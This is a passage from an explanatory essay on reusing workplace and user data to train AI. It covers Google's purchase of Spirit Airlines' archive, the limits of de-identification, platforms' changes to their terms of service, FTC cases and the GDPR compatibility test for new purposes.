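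The union gained allies in October, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a supporting brief and 121 members of Congress wrote to both companies. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*, quotes their warning that removing names and email addresses "does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous".

Google and Spirit filed revised terms on 9 November. Shepardson (2026), in *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*, reported the flight attendants' announcement the next day that they were withdrawing their objection, and Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reported that other unions also dropped theirs. According to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the flight attendants' formal notice, filed on 17 November, made their withdrawal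 conditional on a court order that substantially matched the revised terms.

| Records | Terms in August | Terms in November |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and Teams messages | Sold after de-identification | Sold after de-identification to a higher standard |
| Personnel records | Sold after de-identification | Medical files, drug and alcohol tests, performance reviews, payroll and grievances excluded |
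| Source code and operating data | Sold | Sold |
| Customer profiles | Excluded | Excluded |

Vasile (2026), in *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data*, concludes that Google will still get most of what it originally wanted. The new terms exclude disciplinary records and identity documents and forbid Google to try to identify anyone. An independent assessor, whom the union helps choose, must review the de-identified data. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, reports that Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November and found that the procedures complied with data protection law.

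Nearly every report of the sale cites 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. These round numbers come from the August list, which described Spirit's archive before anyone had removed anything from it. They show how much Spirit put up for sale but are a poor guide to how many messages Google will receive.

### What a failed company's archive is worth

If Google had been buying only the messages, it would have paid about 1.7 cents for each. McCallum reportedly paid $10,000 for the Enron emails, or about 1.6 cents a message. But McCallum bought a copy of emails that FERC had already published, while Spirit's contract barred it from selling the same records to anyone else.

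The archive was cheap by other standards. PPC Land compares its price with Google's licence for Reddit posts, which reportedly costs about $60 million a year. It also quotes an online commenter, Trent Krupp, who guessed that Spirit's data was worth three to five times what Google paid and thought Mercor should have outbid Google and resold the archive to several AI laboratories. A bankruptcy auction is a poor guide to prices because the seller cannot wait for a better offer. Still, other failing companies now have a public price to point to, and a bankruptcy court can approve such a sale within days if nobody objects.

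Developers want these archives mainly for building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software as an employee would. Web text contains plenty of advice on running a business but few records of people doing it. If a part fails on an aircraft in Orlando, for example, a mechanic opens a work order, someone in purchasing looks for the part, a scheduler moves the crew to another flight, and the three coordinate in a dozen chat messages. A developer with these records can see what each person knew, what they did next and whether it worked. The developer could then give an agent the same starting information and compare the agent's decisions with the employees'.

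The records have to stay linked for this to work, because a chat message about a late part is little use without the work order it refers to. Airways makes the same point about Spirit's archive, and notes that Reuters' report on Google's plans did not name a product or model.

### How de-identification works and where it fails

De-identification software uses a simple pattern search to find most identifiers that have a fixed format, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Names have no fixed format, so the software uses a language model to mark words that probably refer to a person. It then deletes or replaces each identifier.

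Spirit's contract required the contractor to preserve "referential integrity", which in practice means using the same substitute everywhere. If Maria Lopez becomes Person 4821 in her emails, she must also be Person 4821 in the maintenance system. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* notes that under the August terms, the same pseudonym would have linked an email to a support ticket, a piece of code and a payroll record. The November terms remove the payroll records but preserve the links between the remaining records.

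Over two decades of work with the Enron emails, researchers have learned what such methods miss. The most obvious problem is leftover identifiers. Ten years after FERC released the emails, Nuix found hundreds of identity numbers in them, although FERC had removed material and many researchers had worked with the corpus. Software has improved a great deal since then, but the archives have also grown. If one in ten of Spirit's 600 million messages named somebody and the software caught 99% of those, it would still miss 600,000.

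Even if software replaced every name with a number, the rest of a message could still identify its writer. An email in which Enron's chief executive explains his resignation in August 2001 is clearly by Jeffrey Skilling. Less famous people are recognisable to anyone who worked with them. Former colleagues could identify the writer of a message about being the only captain in Fort Lauderdale on parental leave that March.

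Writing style can identify people too. In 2008, Ahmed Abbasi and Hsinchun Chen showed that software using features such as word choice and punctuation could usually tell which of 100 candidates had written a set of Enron emails. A year earlier, Ryan Rowe and colleagues had reconstructed part of Enron's hierarchy from email traffic patterns, such as how quickly people replied, without needing the content of the messages. Deleting names does not remove such patterns, and a developer training agents wants to keep them.

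The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a test in July 2026 that accounts for some of this. Under the test, data is not anonymous if someone could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from it, even without linking it to another source. PPC Land notes that Spirit's agreement instead relied on California's privacy law and the federal rule for health data, and that linked records are what the European test addresses.

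The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell noticed that Google was buying Spirit's data on the basis that it would be anonymous, while objecting in two competition cases to sharing search data with rivals because, it said, such data was almost impossible to anonymise. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since search queries are a different kind of data and Google has promised not to identify anyone in Spirit's data. But that promise is needed only because someone could still use Spirit's data to identify people.

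Most of Spirit's former employees probably have little to fear from Google itself, which has no obvious reason to look for them. Later copies are a bigger worry, because the August agreement let Google pass the data to others who accepted the same restrictions, with no limit on how many times it could be passed on. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever such a dataset is copied, licensed or breached, someone finds a way to connect the pieces. Bhatnagar has a commercial interest in saying so, but the history of the Enron corpus supports at least his point that such datasets get copied.

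### Whether employees should have a say

Employers have a reasonable case for deciding alone. The messages are business records that employees wrote in paid time on the company's systems, and many employees know that a manager or a court may read them. Asking everyone would also be impractical. Spirit had 80,000 email accounts, and many of their owners must have left years ago. One person's refusal would also leave holes in other people's conversations. Spirit owed money to its creditors and flight attendants, and the flight attendants' union accepted that the estate could sell data to raise it.

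In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), both lawyers at EPIC, reply on behalf of employees that nobody who took a job at Spirit could have imagined this use. They point out that workplace messages can reveal an illness, a religion or an attempt to organise against management, and that employees could not enforce Google's promises under the original contract because they were not parties to it. They also fear that employers will collect more data about their staff if they know they can sell it in a bankruptcy. One $10 million sale is a weak incentive for a company the size of Spirit, but higher prices would strengthen it.

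The employees have the better argument, because a manager who reads an email to settle a dispute is still using it to run the company, while training another company's product is a different purpose. This does not mean that every employee should have a veto. Individual consent works poorly for messages because a conversation has several authors, as the Iruda case showed, and collective bargaining works better. The flight attendants' union got whole categories of records excluded and a role in choosing the assessor, and the sale still went ahead at the same price.

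Most American workers have no union to do this for them. Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* reports that experts said the objection raised novel legal questions, but it was withdrawn, so the court never had to answer them. One modest reform would be to extend the ombudsman's remit to employees. It should also cover outsiders, such as the suppliers and job applicants who wrote to Spirit, because their messages are in the archive too and neither the ombudsman nor the unions were responsible for representing them.

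## How companies change their terms to allow training

Unlike Spirit's employees, who had no contract with Google, users of a social network or chatbot have a contract with the company that holds their data. They accept its terms of service when they sign up, and those terms usually let the company revise them later. A company that wants to train on its users' data can therefore add permission to its terms, announce the change, and treat continued use of the service as agreement.

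### The parts of a terms change

Suppose the diabetes forum's owner wants to do this. When the nurse joined in 2009, the terms almost certainly included a broad licence to members' posts. The owner adds a clause about training AI models and has to tell members, whether by email, in a pop-up or just by changing the date at the top of a page that hardly anyone visits. The owner also sets a default for members who do nothing and a deadline after which the new terms apply. The clause may cover only future posts, or it may include the archive as well.

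For the nurse, the most important part of the new terms is that they cover archived posts. A member who dislikes a rule about new posts can stop posting. But if the nurse left the forum in 2011, the thread is still there, and the company may email its warning to an address nobody reads.

American contract law requires companies to give some notice when they change their terms, though not much. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the federal appeals court in California refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms that the company had only posted on its website, reasoning that customers have no duty to keep checking whether a contract has changed. A company that emails its users and makes them click "Accept" has a much stronger case for enforcing the new terms, even if few users read them.

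### Whether a licence to display a post covers training

Platforms first asked for broad licences because copyright lets an author forbid copying, and a platform has to copy a photo to store it, shrink it for a phone screen and send it to the user's friends. Users who accept Facebook's terms grant it a worldwide, royalty-free licence to host, copy, modify, distribute and display what they post, and to make derivative works from it. They keep their copyright, and Facebook can pass the licence on to others.

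Read literally, a licence to use and copy a post covers training, because training starts with making a copy. But the licence deals only with copyright, so, like fair use, it doesn't settle what the platform may do with the nurse's health details. Facebook's licence also ends when a user deletes the post. Deletion removes the post from the site, but a model already trained on it keeps whatever it has learned.

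Some companies appear to doubt that their older wording is enough to allow AI training. In November 2024, X, formerly Twitter, added an express right to train AI models on posts, although its licence was already very broad. The addition suggests that X preferred not to rely on the old licence in court, but it does not prove that X lacked permission before, because lawyers often spell out what a contract already allows.

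### Meta's commercial terms

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, already trains models on ordinary users' public posts, which has led to a long dispute in Europe. In October 2026 it published new terms for business accounts that would also have covered the businesses' own websites.

Meta's commercial terms of March 2024 had no clause on crawling, and its advertising terms of August 2025 covered only advertisers' sites, according to Kubicki (2026), in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*. Meta's new commercial terms applied to any business with a Facebook page or an Instagram account, even one that had never bought an advert. A newspaper that posted its headlines on Facebook would have authorised Meta to crawl its website. Meta could then have used the articles to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products, as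 quoted by Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*. Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw no way for a business to refuse except by deleting its account.

Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported the clause on 15 October, about two weeks before it was due to take effect. The next day, Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products" (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*).

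Deleting the word changed less than it seemed to, because Meta could still use the content to develop its business products, including tools that write adverts with AI. Heer (2026), in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, quotes Nieman Lab's report that the revised terms still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt. If they did, a publisher that accepted the terms would have given Meta's crawler permission even if its robots.txt file blocked it.

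On 23 October, Meta postponed its website-crawling terms from 30 October to 20 November, saying it needed time to explain "what's changing and what's not". It promised that site owners could still use robots.txt to state their preferences. But Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*, points out that the contract did not mention robots.txt, so the promise described Meta's practice and publishers could not enforce it.

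The Oslo District Court suspended Meta's new business terms in Norway on 28 October until it could rule on them fully. EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) reports that ten media companies brought the case, while an Associated Press report in The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026) gives the number as 180. The Norwegian publishers' association said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant in its market and that the terms were unreasonable. On the same day, Meta said it would consult publishers before changing anything.

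Two days later Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, opened an investigation. It was concerned that Meta could use businesses' content in its AI features "without those businesses getting a choice on if or how" (CMA, 2026). The CMA could order Google to offer publishers an opt-out because it had already found that Google had entrenched market power in search. It has made no such finding about Meta, so it must first show that Meta is dominant and then that Meta abuses that position through its terms. The first round of evidence gathering is scheduled to last until January 2027 (CMA, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms*, 2026).

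In 2021, the CMA began a similar investigation into whether Meta used data from its advertising customers to improve products that competed with them, such as Facebook Marketplace. According to the CMA, Meta offered to restrict the practice.

Meta formally paused the new terms on 5 November, after a Brazilian court had also blocked them. The existing terms remain in force. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that the existing terms for advertisers already let Meta crawl their websites, including for training. The publishers had therefore stopped Meta from extending this permission to businesses that do not advertise, but advertisers were still subject to it. The CMA's investigation may still lead to its removal, since it covers the existing terms too.

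Meta said it wanted accurate information about products for sale when it recommended adverts, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites". A shoe shop probably would want Meta to know its current prices, but the clause covered any content available through a business's web pages, which for a newspaper means its whole archive. The European Publishers Council proposed that Meta should need separate, express permission for anything beyond the service a business had asked for. Meta could still have checked a shop's prices under that proposal, and it is hard to see what legitimate need would have been left unmet.

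Maria Pallante, the head of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for permission, Meta had implicitly acknowledged that it needed permission. This does not quite follow, because fair use is a defence that a developer may have to argue in court, with uncertain results, and a contract would let Meta avoid doing so.

### Zoom, Anthropic and LinkedIn

In March 2023 the video-calling company Zoom rewrote its terms, giving itself a perpetual licence to use customers' content for purposes that included machine learning and AI. The change attracted little attention until the blog Stack Diary wrote about it on 6 August. The next day Zoom added a promise not to train on audio, video or chats without customers' consent. Many customers found this unconvincing, because the host of a meeting could consent for everyone in it. On 11 August Zoom replaced the promise with a flat statement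 that it did not use such content to train AI models. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, blamed a failure of internal process.

Before August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, generally did not train its models on consumers' chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users of its free and individual paid plans could now choose whether to allow this. A pop-up asked existing users to decide by 28 September, a deadline the company moved to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Users who missed the deadline could not continue using Claude until they decided.

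Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, but the pop-up had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training already set to "On", according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*. Users who pressed the button without changing the switch agreed to training. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, states that users must actively opt out.

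Agreeing also extended how long Anthropic keeps a chat from 30 days to five years. The new terms applied only to chats that users started or resumed after accepting them. Users can change their choice later, and Anthropic will not use deleted chats for future training, but nobody can withdraw a chat from a model already trained on it.

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, had begun training AI models on members' data in the United States and some other countries by 2024. That September, journalists found that the setting that allowed this was switched on before LinkedIn had updated its privacy policy. A year later, LinkedIn announced that it would extend the practice to Europe, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong on 3 November 2025, giving members about six weeks to switch the setting off. LinkedIn included profiles and public posts but not private messages. The Dutch data protection authority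 warned that the data went back to 2003, and urged members to object before the deadline because they could not take their data back afterwards.

| Company and date | Notice | Default | Reach into old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, March 2023 | Revised terms, which few people noticed for four months | Included, with no setting in the terms to refuse | No stated limit |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Pop-up that users had to answer | Switch already on | Only chats that users resume |
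| LinkedIn, November 2025 | Announcement about six weeks ahead | Setting already on | Profiles and public posts from earlier years |
| Meta, October 2026 (paused) | Preview of the terms about two weeks ahead | Included, with no way to refuse except leaving | Whole websites, with their archives |

Anthropic's notice was the hardest to miss, and its change was the only one that excluded most old data. Its default setting, which allowed training, was typical of the industry. In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers, including Anthropic, and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

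Business customers usually get better terms than consumers. Anthropic's change did not apply to companies, governments or universities that buy Claude under its commercial terms. These customers often owe confidentiality to their clients, which is a good reason to exempt them. They also have more bargaining power, because they have lawyers and can move their spending to another provider.

### How Reddit licenses its users' posts

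Platforms can also let other companies train on what their users wrote. Users of Reddit, a discussion forum site, grant it a perpetual and irrevocable licence to their posts, which Reddit may pass on to others. In early 2024, before selling shares to the public, Reddit told investors that it had signed data licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. Google was one of the buyers, and OpenAI made a separate deal that May. Reddit's users received none of this money and had no separate setting to keep their posts out of these deals.

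Reddit has sued companies that took its users' posts without paying. In June 2025 it accused Anthropic of accessing its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked its crawlers from doing so. Anthropic disputed the claims. Reddit based its suit on its user agreement, which bans commercial scraping, and on claims such as trespass on its servers. It did not sue for copyright infringement because its users own the copyright in their posts and have given Reddit only a non-exclusive licence, which does not allow it to sue on their behalf.

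In October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that sell scraping services. It alleged the firms had copied Reddit posts from Google's search results. To show this, Reddit had published a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and it said the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

Reddit's best argument for licensing is that a contract can protect users in ways that scraping cannot. Reddit requires its licensees to connect to a system that notifies them when a user deletes a post, so that they can delete their copies too. This gives some protection to a user who regrets a post about an illness, but only as long as Reddit keeps requiring it.

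### The FTC's view of changed promises

In March 2024 Reddit disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was asking about its sale of users' posts for AI training. The FTC's main power here comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that would affect their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

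The FTC first challenged a company's change to its privacy policy in 2004, in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' details without their explicit consent. In 2003 it rented them to marketers, including the ages of customers' children, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC called the renting deceptive because it broke the promise. It also called the new policy unfair because Gateway applied it to people who had given their details under the old one. Gateway agreed to get customers' express consent before applying any such change to data it already held, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the renting.

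In February 2024 FTC staff warned that an AI company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The warning is guidance and creates no new rule. Under this reasoning, a change is fairly safe if it covers only new data and users have to acknowledge it. A change that also covers data already collected is riskier, though LinkedIn's was at least not surreptitious.

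The FTC's case against OkCupid, a dating site, shows how slowly this protection can work. In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, an image recognition start-up. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*, Clarifai was not providing a service to OkCupid, and an OkCupid founder had invested in it. The FTC alleged that OkCupid shared the data contrary to its own privacy policy, without telling users or letting them decline. It also alleged "extensive efforts to conceal and deny" what had happened, according to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*.

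OkCupid and its affiliate Match settled with the FTC on 30 March 2026, nearly twelve years after the transfer. The proposed order forbids them to misrepresent how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). They paid nothing, and the settlement did not directly address the photos Clarifai already had, according to PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026). The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, later deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

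OkCupid lost because it had made a fairly clear promise. A company whose old policy let it use data to "improve our services" can argue that training is an improvement and that nothing has changed. South Korea's regulator rejected much the same argument from Scatter Lab, the maker of Iruda. But the FTC's doctrine is weaker against vague policies, so lawyers have a reason to write them.

### Whether people notice changes and use opt-outs

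Few people read terms even when they first accept them. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and reported in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Most who opened it read only a small part.

In another experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Nearly three-quarters chose a quick sign-up that skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service required members to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. Students who believe they are helping to test a website may be especially careless. But Zoom's customers included large companies with legal departments, and its new terms still drew little comment for four months.

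Defaults also strongly affect people who do see the question. Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse (2002) asked people who had filled in an online health survey whether they would accept invitations to more surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to receive the invitations, while 96% stayed on the list when they had to tick a box to refuse them. About half of the people therefore went along with whichever option was the default.

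Even fewer people use opt-outs that they have to look for. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020) studied AdChoices, an American scheme that lets people refuse targeted adverts by clicking a small icon and following the instructions. They found that 0.23% of adverts were shown to people who had opted out, although surveys regularly find that far more people dislike targeted advertising.

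None of these studies measured how many people refused AI training. Developers know how many of their users refuse but seldom publish the figure. A pop-up like Anthropic's probably gets many more refusals than an icon or a setting several menus down, and news coverage can prompt people to look for a setting they would otherwise have missed. Still, a low opt-out rate would be poor evidence that users agree with training.

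### The case for including people by default

Companies have several reasons for using data from everyone who does not object. If people had to opt in, companies would get much less data, and it would come disproportionately from enthusiasts. A chatbot that learned mainly from programmers' conversations might serve parents or nurses badly. Anthropic also says that users' chats help it detect scams and abuse and make it less likely to flag harmless conversations by mistake. People who refuse benefit from this too, so a company can reasonably worry that too few would volunteer.

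The companies are probably right that they would collect much less data with an opt-in, as the health survey suggests. But the same result undermines their claim that users who stay in have chosen to do so. If about half of people accept the default, the company has made the choice for them. The argument about a balanced sample is also weaker than it looks, because opt-outs skew the sample too, by leaving out people who follow the news or know where to find a setting.

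A company could ask users whether it may train on their new data without preselecting an answer. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied an American firm that required new employees to say yes or no to a pension savings plan by a deadline. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. The increase might be smaller for AI training, because people have more reason to want a pension than to train a chatbot, but the study shows that asking everyone can bring in many people who would not have volunteered. Anthropic's pop-up already made users answer before they could continue, so the company would only have had to leave the switch unset.

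Consent is harder to get for old posts, because people who have left a service won't see a pop-up. LinkedIn takes silence as agreement, but some silent members have not logged in for years and may not know they were asked. Companies should leave such people's data out until they return and agree. If a nurse had left a forum, for example, its owner could not train on the nurse's old thread, perhaps ever, and a model would lose some useful advice about insulin and night shifts.

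## The legal test for a new purpose

In the United States, a company that finds a new use for people's data mainly has to avoid breaking its own promises. In the European Union, it must also be able to show that the new use fits its original purpose for collecting the data. This rule is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

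### What purpose limitation requires

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. A controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. Lawyers call this rule purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) divides it into the duty of purpose specification, which applies before a company collects any data, and the duty of compatible use, which applies when the company later wants to do something else with the data.

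The EU's requirement to specify a purpose partly addresses the problem of vague policies, which are hard to challenge in America. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a purpose such as "improving user experience" was generally too vague. A year later the Dutch regulator ordered Google to change its practices because "the provision of the Google service" was not a specific enough purpose.

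Compatible use allows an organisation to reuse data for a new purpose, as long as that purpose is compatible with the original one. A gym that records members' arrivals to check their subscriptions may also use the records to plan its opening hours, but it almost certainly could not sell them to a health insurer.

Even a compatible use needs a legal ground. The GDPR has six, including consent, a contract with the person, and a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. The gym would probably rely on legitimate interest to plan its hours. Even a strong commercial interest in the sale to the insurer would not make that sale compatible. As Biega and Finck explain, a controller cannot justify an incompatible purpose by finding another legal ground, although it can ask people to consent to the new purpose or rely on a law that authorises it.

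Lawyers have disagreed about whether a compatible use needs its own legal ground, because an explanatory recital in the GDPR suggests that the original ground is enough. Regulators have moved away from that reading. The French data protection authority, CNIL, requires controllers to identify a valid ground even when the new use is compatible, and to inform the people concerned. Its British counterpart, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), changed its guidance in 2022, according to the update notes in the ICO's *Principle (b)*, and now tells organisations to consider whether a change of purpose needs a new ground.

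The compatibility test matters most for data a company already holds, because the company can avoid the test for data it has yet to collect. CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) explains that a controller needs no test for purposes it planned and told people about when it collected their data. A website that opens today can announce at sign-up that it trains models, and then needs only a legal ground.

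### A travel site's private messages

Suppose a travel site has let travellers and guesthouse owners write to each other since 2016. It told members that it kept their messages to deliver them and to investigate fraud. Now it wants to use the whole archive to train a chat model that answers travel questions. In one message, a traveller tells an owner in Lisbon that she uses a wheelchair, that she and her wife will arrive after midnight, and that their home will be empty for two weeks.

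Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors that the company must consider, without giving them weights or a passing score.

The first factor is any link between the old purpose and the new one. Both concern travel, but delivering a message does not require learning from it. In *Digi* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a test database to find and fix errors. The court saw a concrete link, because such errors could disrupt the service customers were paying for. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports CNIL's view that a cloud provider reusing a client's data to improve its cloud services could pass the test with appropriate safeguards, while reuse for commercial prospecting would most likely fail. A chat model is further from the original service than a bug fix, since the messages would reach the right people just as well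 without it.

The context of collection counts heavily against the travel site. CNIL directs controllers to consider what people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company. The traveller wrote to one guesthouse owner in 2016, when she had no reason to think that a company would use her message to build a chatbot. Biega and Finck point out that people get used to whatever companies do, so a test based on expectations can make a practice acceptable merely because it has spread. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* limits this problem by basing the test on what a person could reasonably expect "at the moment its processing began". On that approach, the site could not use the publicity about AI training since 2022 to justify reusing a message from 2016, though it could make a slightly better case for one from 2025.

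The third factor, the nature of the data, also weighs against the company. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sexual orientation, religion and several other matters. The traveller's message reveals two of these, and other guests ask about halal breakfasts or the way to a shrine. A keyword search would not find all such messages. Biega (2023), in *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*, argues that a careful assessment should also consider what someone could predict from the data, and cites earlier work that inferred people's sexual orientation from their film ratings. Sensitive data also needs a justification under a separate article of the GDPR, such as explicit consent, whether or not the new purpose is compatible.

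The possible consequences depend largely on how much the model memorises. If it only learns that guests who arrive late often ask about keys, the traveller loses nothing and may benefit from the assistant. If it stores her message and repeats it to a stranger, it could reveal that she has a disability or that a house is empty. The second outcome is much less likely for any one message, but the archive holds millions of messages, so it could still happen to someone.

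Safeguards, the last factor, can reduce these risks. The company could replace names with codes, delete threads that mention illness, test the finished model for memorised passages and let members object before training starts. The Enron and Spirit archives show that many people remain recognisable after their names are replaced. Better software would hide identities more effectively, but no safeguard changes what the traveller expected when she sent her message.

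The company would therefore probably fail the test. Under the rule of thumb in the ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse*, a new purpose is likely to be incompatible if it is very different from the old one, would surprise people, or would affect them in an unjustified way. Training on private messages would surprise nearly everyone who wrote them. The company would need consent from everyone in a conversation to safely use the whole thread.

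### The same site's public reviews

The answer changes if the company trains on ten years of public reviews but not on the messages. Suppose the same traveller posted a review after her stay, warning other wheelchair users about a step in the shower.

The link is now close, because she wrote the review to help strangers choose where to stay, and an assistant that recommends guesthouses has the same purpose. The context has changed too, since she knew that anyone could read the review, and the Article 29 Working Party treated publication as relevant to the test. The mention of her wheelchair is still health data, but the GDPR relaxes its ban on using sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves. Repeating a warning she wanted people to see could do little further harm, and the company could easily remove usernames.

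The company could probably use the reviews to train a travel assistant, though it would still need a legal ground and would have to tell the reviewers. Its case for training a general-purpose model that also writes poems and computer code would be weaker, because that purpose has almost no link to choosing a guesthouse. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) also warns that even people who know that others may reuse their public posts do not expect it in every situation. The reviews contain data about other people too. If a guest named a receptionist in a 2017 review and accused them of rudeness, the receptionist did not make that information public, and removing the guest's username would not protect the receptionist.

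### When another company trains the model

If the travel site sells the reviews to an AI developer, CNIL expects the site to carry out the compatibility test, because handing over the data is itself a new use. The buyer has to check that nobody created or shared the dataset in a manifestly unlawful way. If the buyer relies on consent that the site obtained, it must be able to prove that people gave it, and a contract clause in which the seller guarantees this is not enough.

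According to CNIL, the test applies when the same controller changes its purpose. A developer that scrapes the reviews is collecting data for the first time, so it only needs its purpose to be clear and legitimate from the start. The travel site must therefore pass a test that the scraper doesn't face, but the difference is smaller in practice than it seems, because a scraper that relies on legitimate interest must also take people's expectations into account.

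CNIL also recommends limits on scraping that would have helped the nurse from the diabetes forum. It tells developers not to collect data from sites that use robots.txt to refuse scraping. As an additional safeguard, it suggests keeping a list of particularly sensitive sites, such as health forums, to exclude by default.

### The presumption for research and statistics

Under an exception in Article 5(1)(b), regulators must not consider a new purpose incompatible with the old one if a controller reuses data for scientific or historical research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with appropriate safeguards. The five factors could therefore be irrelevant if an AI company's training counts as "research" or "statistics".

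CNIL rejects the argument that training a model is a statistical purpose. A company that counts how many guests arrive after midnight has a statistical purpose because it wants the figure itself, whereas a company that trains a model uses statistical techniques only to build a working model. Biega and Finck are more open to the argument, suggesting that training a model on many people's data might count as statistical analysis, but applying the model to one person would not. On their reading, a company may use the statistical exception to forecast how many customers will leave next year, but not which ones.

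CNIL's view suits chat models better, because the GDPR's recitals require statistical results to be aggregate data, not personal data. A model that can repeat the traveller's message does not meet that condition, and a developer can rarely be sure that a model trained on private messages will not repeat them. CNIL may still go too far when it insists that the figures must be an end in themselves, since the recitals let people use statistical results for further purposes.

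The argument about research is harder to settle because the GDPR's recitals describe scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Biega and Finck add that a company's job titles do not show who is doing research, since Google, for example, places research scientists in engineering teams, where many build products.

In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted guidelines that set out six factors for recognising research, then opened them to public comment. Under the guidelines, a project that satisfies all six is presumed to be research; otherwise, the controller has to justify the label. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that research for profit can qualify, while internal analytics done only for marketing cannot. The EDPB (2026) explains in a factsheet that a company can reuse data for research even if it collected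 the data for an unrelated purpose, but it still needs a legal ground and safeguards.

Commercial training falls between those two examples. A company laboratory that studies how travellers describe disability and publishes its methods would have a fair claim, but a product team that trains a chatbot and keeps its methods secret would have a poor one, even if it learns something new. EDRi (2026), a European network of civil rights groups, objects that a definition in the European Commission's proposed amendment to the GDPR would extend exemptions meant for science to large-scale commercial AI development.

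CNIL also requires a new compatibility test before anyone reuses a research dataset for another purpose, and the special research exemptions no longer apply to that reuse. This rule covers the dataset but does not clearly cover a model that researchers have already trained on it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close this gap by limiting the purposes of models themselves.

### Measuring compatibility

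Two careful lawyers could weigh the five factors differently, and they have few decisions to guide them. Biega searched a public database of GDPR penalties in August 2023 and found one case that cited Article 6(4), in which the controller had not carried out the test. Biega wanted to know whether a computer could carry out part of it.

Biega deliberately chose a small change of purpose. A film service has used its customers' ratings to recommend films in some genres, and it now adds another genre. The question is whether recommending the new films is compatible with recommending the old ones. She tried to measure the link between the two purposes with MovieLens-100k, a public dataset in which 943 people gave 100,000 ratings to 1,682 films in 18 genres.

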